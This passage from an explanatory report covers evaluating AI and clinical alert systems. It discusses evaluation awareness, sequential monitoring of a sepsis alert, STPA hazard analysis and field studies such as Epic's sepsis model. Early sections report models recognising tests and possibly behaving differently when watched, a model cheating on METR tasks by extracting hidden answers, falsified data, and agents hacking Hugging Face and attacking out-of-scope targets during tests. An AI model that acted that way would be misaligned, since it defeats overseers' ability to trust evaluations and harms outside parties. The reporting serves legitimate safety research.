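In a similar 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different records and questions, so the trend within each company's models is better evidence of growth than a comparison between the studies. Some of the apparent skill may also come from the records. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than other conversations. This effect persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages, so tests built from old conversations may have the same problem.

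A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so evaluators also count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in up to a third of some runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, according to OpenAI, Apollo found them in 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5 and 41.1% from GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% from Astra at the highest effort.

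Rates depend heavily on the model and the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model's awareness of evaluation is significant and "not always verbalized", so written reasoning does not reveal everything.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it treats the consequences as imaginary. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, and more runs would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

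It is less clear whether today's models behave like this agent. Researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activations linked to awareness of being tested. But when others inserted remarks about being tested into open models' reasoning, or removed them, the answers barely changed. The UK institute could not tell how much Astra's frequent reasoning about a simulation influenced its attacks. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It concluded, however, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model, because awareness of being tested was high and the time for testing was short. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case in which, for a similar reason, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment.

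### Cheating and escape

A model can also exploit the way testers score it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

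| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a dishonest attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while excluding such attempts removes much of the evidence on long tasks. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

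In July 2026 an evaluation caused harm outside the test when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how they did it. Anyone who plans to test a dangerous ability therefore has to show that the test is safe to run.

### Checking the conditions of use

Some checks don't require knowing who had sepsis. Before scoring a patient, the software can confirm that the patient meets the conditions of the alert's operational design domain, such as age and ward. If the patient doesn't meet them, the software should show "no score available" rather than a low risk score, which might reassure a nurse.

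Individual patients can meet every condition even as the population as a whole drifts, so the hospital can also compare this month's ages, lactate values and alarm rate with those in the calibration data. A sudden rise in lactate across all wards on the day a new machine arrives suggests a measurement fault. Agents need similar checks on their actions. Qi and colleagues list limits on which tools an agent may use, monitors for unusual behaviour and tamper-evident logs.

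These checks are quick but indirect. An influx of younger patients might set off a warning without making the alert less accurate, and a new strain of bacteria could make sepsis harder to detect without changing any average. The hospital has to count missed cases to find out whether the alert still misses at most 20% of them.

### A test that staff can read at any time

Repeating an ordinary test every month causes too many false alarms. An alert exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of failing each test, and up to a 46% chance of failing at least once in twelve months. A sequential test avoids this, and the hospital can run one with a pocket calculator.

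The hospital keeps a running score for its sepsis alert, starting at 1. For each sepsis case, it multiplies the score by 1.8 if the alert missed the case and by 0.8 if the alert caught it. When the score reaches 20, the hospital raises an alarm about the alert.

If the true miss rate is 20%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, however long the game lasts. So if the alert's chance of a miss never exceeds 20%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if staff look at the score after every case for years, and however the patients change.

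If the true miss rate is 40%, the score typically grows by a factor of 1.8^0.4 × 0.8^0.6, or about 1.107, per case and reaches 20 after about 30 sepsis cases. At 20 cases a month, that takes about six weeks, though chance can easily halve or double the time. Six misses in a row would be enough on their own to bring the score to 20.

The multipliers determine which problems the test can find. With these multipliers, if the true miss rate is 25%, the score tends to shrink by 2% per case and may never reach 20. Multipliers of 1.25 and 0.9375 are also fair at a 20% miss rate and would detect the smaller rise to 25%, but only after about 400 cases, or twenty months.

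A long good record also delays the alarm. After 100 cases with 15 misses, the score is about 0.00004. If the miss rate then jumped to 40%, the alarm would take about 130 cases, instead of about 30 from a score of 1. The hospital can restart the score at 1 every six months, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Late and altered labels

The running score can't include a patient until doctors have reviewed the chart, which may not happen until weeks after discharge. If the review takes two months, the alarm comes after three and a half months rather than six weeks. In the meantime, staff can watch for cruder signs of trouble, such as patients with an infection who go to intensive care without an earlier alert.

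A harder problem is that the alert changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 20 patients develop sepsis in a month and the alert catches 16. Those 16 get antibiotics early, and half of them never become ill enough to meet the recorded criteria for sepsis. The records then contain 8 catches and 4 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 33% instead of 20%. The sequential test would probably raise an alarm within about five months, even though the alert is within its limit and helping patients.

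The bias can also make the miss rate look too low. Staff may order fewer blood tests for patients without an alert. If two of the four missed patients never get a diagnosis, and the 16 catches all stay on record, the miss rate looks like 2 in 18, or 11%, instead of 4 in 20, or 20%. Retraining on these records would pass the same errors on to the next version.

One remedy is to have doctors review patients' charts, as they do to check the sepsis labels, without knowing whether the alert fired. They would still have to judge what would have happened to a patient who was treated early if that treatment had not been given early. Silencing the alert for a small random group of patients would give cleaner data, but it would withhold a warning that may save lives, so an ethics committee would have to approve it.

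### The duty to monitor

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must set up and document post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Makers of medical devices, who already have monitoring duties under other EU law, can add the new elements to their existing plans.

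The monitoring duty falls on the provider, but the hospital has most of the data. Article 26 therefore requires deployers, such as the hospital, to monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider of risks, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 72 does not specify a statistical test or a threshold for action. A provider that only collected complaints would have difficulty claiming that it actively collects data, but Article 72 allows much weaker methods than a running count of misses. It will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

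Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no general requirement for deployers to monitor AI systems and no standard, mandatory channel for reporting failures. Aviation and medicine have had such channels for decades.

### The case for testing before release

Several evaluators doubt that companies' safety policies should rely so heavily on tests just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that such tests suit products whose main risk is to the consumer, like cars and toys, whereas a powerful model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI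 model is safe* that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

Others in the NPR report defend the results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers them among the best available evidence on AI model safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research finds it very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the tested settings, but he thinks there is strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for long-term goals.

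The objections are strongest for general-purpose models that can recognise a test. They hardly apply to the sepsis alert, which computes the same score from the same measurements whether or not anyone is testing it. Monitoring cannot replace testing before deployment. An alert that misses 40% of cases would almost always fail the test on 200 stored records, without harm to any patient. If the hospital relied on monitoring alone, the alert would miss about 12 patients before monitoring triggered an alarm, six more than the limit allows.

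Developers can learn more from a language model's bad test result than from a good one. If an agent attacks targets outside its task, developers have something to fix, even if the agent believed the targets were simulated. An agent that behaves perfectly may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to hide it.

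Hobbhahn objects mainly to the timing, and some evaluators want outside testing during training. That would catch dangers that arise before release, but the Hugging Face attack also began inside a developer's own test.

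## Analysing hazards in the people and organisations around a system

Testing and monitoring count a system's errors, but software can meet its specification and still cause an accident. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite a National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs. The rest came from a poor understanding of what the software had to do or from problems in using it.

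*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes two incidents in which no part broke. In the first, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this noise, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In the second, rental cars brought ferries in Washington State to a standstill because an anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off.

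Nancy Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Traditional analysts divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the figures. Leveson and Thomas object that this works only if the components act independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. This method also treats failures as random, but a gap in the requirements causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

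In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied Leveson's work to AI and stressed the role of institutions. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system did not account for what a wrong accusation would do to a family, and that families needed a proper way to contest it. A more accurate classifier would have harmed fewer families, but those it still wrongly flagged would have been no better able to contest the accusation.

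### Lessons from disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of past disasters that are also present in the AI industry. The title refers to the AUROC score, also called AUC, and to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars.

| Unlearned lesson | Disasters | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger; Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
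| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto them |
| Staff are always in a rush | Chernobyl; the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies race each other and release products before they are stable |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl; cybersecurity incidents | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
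| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's self-driving car; Air France 447; Chernobyl | Providers rely on a "human in the loop", who then takes the blame |

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at such temperatures, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept them from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need the power to affect decisions as well as the freedom to disagree. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates could endanger the bank. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

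In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure the way the front of a car takes an impact. People who only supervise a machine tend to become inattentive. According to Dobbe, American accident investigators said the driver's conduct was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and an inadequate safety culture.

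The paper selects disasters and then looks at the conditions that preceded them, so its cases can't show how much haste raises the risk. It also describes these conditions as widespread in the technology industry, where most hurried companies never cause a catastrophe. The cases are better evidence that a system can fail while its parts work as designed, since one real example is enough to prove that.

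Kroll and colleagues also describe a helpful practice at large internet companies, which agree in advance how much downtime a service may have and delay new features once it has used up this "error budget". Managers can override the rule, but they give something up when they do. The hospital could likewise decide, before it buys the sepsis alert, who will switch it off and after how many missed cases.

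### Five ways to leave people out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for researchers who leave the social setting out of their analysis.

The framing trap is examining a model but not the people who act on its output. Some American courts use a score to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Its makers might guarantee a limit on racial disparities if judges follow the recommended thresholds. A judge who follows only some recommendations is in effect using different thresholds, so the guarantee no longer holds.

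The portability trap is moving a tool to a new setting without asking what it depended on in the old one. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. A sepsis alert from a hospital with doctors on every ward all night could fail in the same way at a hospital where the nurse has to phone a doctor at home.

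Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they replace a disputed concept with a formula. Under an American guideline, a hiring test may be discriminatory if one group passes at less than 80% of another group's rate. Some researchers have turned this ratio into a definition of fairness. In law, the ratio is only the first step. The employer can then argue that the test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative.

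New technology also changes the organisation that adopts it, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over authority. Finally, people who start with a technology may never ask whether they need it, which is the solutionism trap. If defendants miss court hearings because they are poor, paying their bus fares might help more than a better risk score.

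Selbst and colleagues accept that no analysis can include everything. They suggest including at least one technical and one social element, which for the alert could be the software and the night shift.

### The sepsis alert as a control problem

Leveson's method for analysing such a system is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *RL-STPA* (2026) lists its steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive safety requirements.

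Losses are the outcomes to prevent. The hospital might list serious harm from sepsis that staff could have treated earlier, harm from treatment for sepsis that a patient doesn't have, and harm to other patients while staff deal with alarms. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is that a patient is developing sepsis and nobody who could treat it knows. An infection itself doesn't count, because the hospital can't control who arrives with one. Reversing the hazard gives the first constraint, that somebody who can treat the patient must know in time.

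The analysts then map who controls whom and what feedback each controller gets.

| Controller | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert software | Fires, or stays silent | Vital signs and blood results; the nurse's response |
| Nurse | Examines the patient, calls a doctor, or dismisses the alert | The alert; the patient's condition |
| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | The nurse's report; test results |
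| Hospital managers | Set the threshold, staffing and training | Missed cases; alarms per shift; staff complaints |
| Provider | Updates the software | Data and incident reports from hospitals |
| Authorities | Set rules and can order a product off the market | Reports of serious incidents |

A map like this helps analysts find missing feedback. If the software gets no record of treatment orders, it may keep sending alerts for patients who are already on antibiotics. If managers see only the miss rate, they won't find out that nurses have stopped answering the alerts. Controllers also rely on a picture of what they control, and Leveson argues that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. For example, a nurse may believe that a patient without an alert can't have sepsis.

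Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists the ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Someone may fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. He also gives templates for turning each into a constraint. The hospital's analysis might include these:

| Unsafe action | How it creates a hazard | Constraint |
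|---|---|---|
| The alert does not fire | The laboratory feed is down, and nurses take silence as good news | Within 10 minutes of losing the feed, the software must show "no score available" |
| The alert fires when it should not | It repeats for a patient who is already getting treatment | The software must not repeat the alert once treatment has begun |
| The alert fires too late | The patient is already in shock | The software must recalculate the score within 10 minutes of each new result |
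| The alert stops too soon | One dismissal silences it for the rest of the stay | A dismissal must lapse after four hours, or sooner if the score rises |
| The nurse ignores a correct alert | There are too many alarms, and most are false | Managers must limit alarms per nurse and shift, and unanswered alerts must go to a second nurse |

Analysts also have to ask why an unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 15% of patients with sepsis, and 85% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. If 20 patients have sepsis each month, it flags 17 of them and about 96 patients who do not. If the alarm sounds ten times per flagged patient, once for each new set of vital signs, nurses hear about 1,130 alarms a month. There is a 38% chance that none of the next six patients it flags will have sepsis. Telling nurses to pay more attention would not change these figures.

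Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. The software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they pressed the pedals longer and harder than they would in a real aircraft. The best remedy was to add the missing feedback rather than retrain the pilots or strengthen the pedals.

### Hazards that remain when the claim is true

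The hospital claims that the alert misses at most 20% of sepsis patients. Suppose it misses three of the 20 cases each month, or 15%, and that nurses recognised 10 of the 20 in time before the hospital had the alert. If they now answer every alarm and still notice half of the patients the alert misses, they help 18 or 19 of the 20. But if they rely on the alert instead of looking for sepsis themselves and dismiss 40% of the correct alarms, they help only about 10. The hospital's claim is still true, but patients are no better off than before, and staff have about 96 false alarms to deal with.

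The definition of a miss also leaves out how much warning the alert gives. The alert counts as successful even if it fires only one minute before a doctor orders treatment. If doctors on a ward are slow to recognise sepsis, the alert has longer to fire and its miss rate looks better. The hospital therefore needs to set a separate minimum warning time.

Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk over time, especially under pressure to save money. Managers who see a low miss rate might cut one nurse from the night shift, which would leave fewer people to answer the alarms. Records of how quickly nurses answer would show the problem before patients died.

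Leveson's design principles offer some protection. Operators should have more than one way to act, and they should be able to act in small steps and to notice and reverse mistakes in time. On the ward, this could mean letting nurses call the doctor without an alert, letting doctors order a quick blood test before antibiotics, and having the next shift review every alert a nurse has dismissed.

### Three layers of evaluation

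STPA produces constraints, but somebody still has to test whether they hold. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative AI at three layers. The capability layer covers what the system produces when tested on its own, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic layer covers its effects on institutions and society after wide adoption. They found that most existing safety evaluations dealt with capability.

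For the sepsis alert, the miss rate on stored records belongs to the capability layer, and a trial of how nurses respond on a normal shift belongs to the interaction layer. At the systemic layer, bacteria could become more resistant if many hospitals treat false alarms with antibiotics, and new nurses might never learn to recognise sepsis without the alert.

Evidence at the outer layers is harder to collect and arrives later. A computer can score 200 records in minutes, while resistance takes years to develop and has many other causes. This is a reason to start collecting such evidence early, since good results on stored records do not measure effects at these layers.

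### Who decides what counts as a loss

An STPA team lists the losses first, and a loss left off the list never gets a constraint. Doctors and engineers may not think to include the fear of a patient woken at three in the morning for unexplained blood tests. Dobbe wants vulnerable people to have "a seat at the table" in decisions about a system's design and controls. He warns that any formal method, including STPA, gives some people power over others.

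Kroll and colleagues describe successful participation in Wikipedia's ORES project, which used machine learning. Community members could raise problems, audit trial versions, adjust settings and relabel training data. They resolved many biases and errors, but only because the whole project gave them this power. The paper also cites a study of the American AI industry, which found that companies mostly sought commercially useful comments, asked for them late, and rarely included affected people who did not use the product. Patients on the ward belong to this last group because they never touch the software.

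The hospital could consult former sepsis patients, relatives and night nurses before it chooses a product, since their views can change little once managers have signed the contract. These groups could add to the list of losses and help to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If patients want at most 10% of cases missed and nurses refuse any more alarms, the model may not be able to meet both demands. The hospital would then have to hire staff, find a better model or do without an alert.

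### Numbers and repeatability

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. A hospital can use it to find out that nurses may ignore alarms, but not how often they will, so the hospital can't choose between two products using STPA alone. Leveson considers such probabilities unknowable, and an invented figure would be worse than none, but some can be measured, such as the share of correct alarms that nurses answer.

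Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to include people and organisations in the calculation of risk. Engineers often describe risk as a list of accident scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. The paper adds a variable for sociotechnical alignment, STA:

*R* = STA × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

STA is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the technology, its operators and the organisation work well together and so reduce the risk, while a value above 1 means they increase it. Analysts would estimate STA from measures such as the AI's transparency, operators' training and the strength of the safety culture.

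Flehmig and colleagues illustrate this with a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether escaping gas will exceed the flammable limit in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data would normally lower the calculated risk. But the researchers point out that these additions could raise the real risk if operators don't understand the monitor or don't know what to do when it contradicts the AI.

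The example is qualitative and gives no value for STA, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not validate the variable. They leave open how to weight the measures and define "×" only as an interaction, so the formula does not yet produce a number. If the likelihood of an accident already allows for operators who ignore warnings, multiplying by STA would also count their behaviour twice. For now, the variable is more useful as a reminder to consider people than as a measurement.

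Repeatability is a problem because two teams may draw different maps and find different hazards. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA and cite presentations at its workshops, so the claim needs independent confirmation. A longer list may also contain scenarios that would never happen. Their best evidence comes from cases where analysts studied a system without knowing about an accident it had caused, and only those using STPA found the cause.

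The hospital can check how complete its analysis is by having two teams work separately. Suppose they find 30 and 24 unsafe actions, with 18 on both lists. Ecologists use similar overlaps to estimate animal populations, and their formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 24 / 18, or 40 unsafe actions. The teams found 36 between them, so about four have been missed. The true number is probably higher, because an action that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other too.

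The constraints can also cause problems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents arise from complexity, and critics fear that added controls make a system more complex. Passing unanswered alerts to a second nurse, for example, gives that nurse more alarms. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who holds that controls help if analysts derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it. She thinks removing the hazard is better still, in this case by reducing false alarms. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

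### Dangers that come with the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the general abilities of advanced models, such as evading human control. STPA suits downstream safety because it starts with a particular setting, such as a hospital or factory. It is less clear what to do about abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting.

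Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone. They mainly discuss misuse, such as phishing. A phishing email may look like any other request to open a link, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners, belong outside the model. The exceptions are for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

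In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. The evidence since 2024 supports this modest claim.

In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped attacking targets outside its task once testers made the limits more explicit. The model was the same, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that its behaviour depends on the setting. But a model without the skill to carry out such attacks would have been harmless under either set of instructions. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face during a test, rather than while a customer was using them. Better isolation, which is a property of the system, might have stopped them, but it was needed because of what the models could do.

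Kroll and colleagues reject the question of risk "from AI" altogether, partly because it draws attention away from present harms to hypothetical inventions. Their concern about priorities is fair, but it doesn't apply to attacks that have already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to considering such dangers. They want outsiders to use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers could do with new models, which requires measuring a model's abilities before anyone knows exactly how they will be used. In 2024 they argued that a model's information on pathogens added little because the hard part was the laboratory work. That argument depends on what models can help with, so it needs checking again for each new model.

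A hazard analysis can include these abilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. To meet this constraint, developers have to test the model as well as its surroundings. They cannot enforce it after publishing a model for anyone to download, because other people decide which safeguards to use.

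## What studies of deployed systems have found

A hazard analysis can predict that nurses will ignore an alert, but only a study of the system in use can show how often they do and how much it matters. Researchers have used several designs for such studies.

| Design | Case | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Epic's sepsis model | Error rates on patients the developer never saw | Whether patients do better |
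| Observation at work | Google's eye screening in Thailand | Why staff and equipment depart from the plan | How common the problems are elsewhere |
| Randomised trial | Chatbots as medical advisers | Whether using the system changes people's decisions | Whether the result holds outside the trial |
| Pilot | Amsterdam's welfare model | How the system handles live cases before full adoption | Rare failures and effects on small groups |
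| Fleet record | Waymo's driverless taxis | Rates of uncommon harms | How people would have driven the same trips |

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to use the system or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a clear difference between them is probably due to the system. Researchers who use the other designs have to estimate what would have happened without the system, or not address that question.

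### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts rarely gave doctors new information.

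Most of the gap came from the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which is the kind of leakage described earlier, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan (2024) later reported that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

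Epic replied, in a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced the alarms, but it would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at the low threshold, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The disagreement over how to define sepsis has more substance. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

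Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems while the old version ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the field results broadly supported the developer's figures.

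With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, nurses would still get many false alarms, because the model flagged between three and seven patients without sepsis for each patient with it. The threshold needed was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more sepsis cases than Emory does.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their blood count was ready, because the model gives them no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught 42% of cases.

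Live alerts are also hard to test because an alert may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version also sent alerts, so the earlier rates may be biased in the same way.

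A randomised trial of Epic's original model, published by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, measured whether patients did better, which none of these studies did. In the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital, they showed the alert to doctors and pharmacists for about half of 598 patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. One small trial in one department is not enough to settle whether the alert helps patients. But a mediocre alert may be useful when a pharmacist can get the drugs ready, and AUROC does not measure that effect.

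### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and often wait weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. Google developed a model that reads them in minutes. In a 2019 study of 25,326 stored photographs from the programme, all of them clear enough to grade, the model caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders caught 74%.

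Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then visited 11 clinics that had begun to use the model, watched the nurses work and interviewed them. Their 2020 paper reports that in the first six months the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses submitted, or 21%, as too poor to read. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken for the photographs. Google had set a strict standard for image quality to avoid wrong readings, so nurses had to spend time retaking pictures. They also needed an internet connection to upload each image. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

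The study's rules required patients whose pictures the system rejected to see a specialist at a hospital. For some, this meant a long journey and a day without pay for a visit they might not have needed. Some nurses thought this was unreasonable and discouraged patients from taking part. The team later changed the rule so that a specialist first looked at the rejected picture and the patient's records.

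Beede's team learned why a model that did so well on stored photographs was hard to use. They could not have learned this from a larger set of stored photographs if it also left out the bad ones. They did not try to measure how many cases the model missed, and a few weeks of watching nurses would have been a poor way to do so.

In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, including researchers from Google, reported a test of the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, with specialists checking the results. The model caught 91% of the cases that threatened patients' sight, compared with 85% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. About a third of all patients still needed a referral, for reasons that included unreadable pictures and poor eyesight, and screening does little for them if the clinic can't get them to a hospital.

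### Chatbots as medical advisers

Language models do well on medical exams, but an exam question contains all the relevant facts. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when an ordinary person has to supply those facts.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

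When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group did no worse at choosing the right action and named a relevant condition more often, in 47.0% of cases.

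The transcripts suggest several reasons. Many participants left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside other suggestions, but participants didn't always pick it. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

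The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Developers who test a medical chatbot on simulated users may therefore get results that are much too favourable.

The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The three models are also well out of date. A newer model that asks more questions could draw out the missing symptoms, but confirming that would require repeating the trial with people, since a higher exam score would not show it.

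### Amsterdam's welfare model

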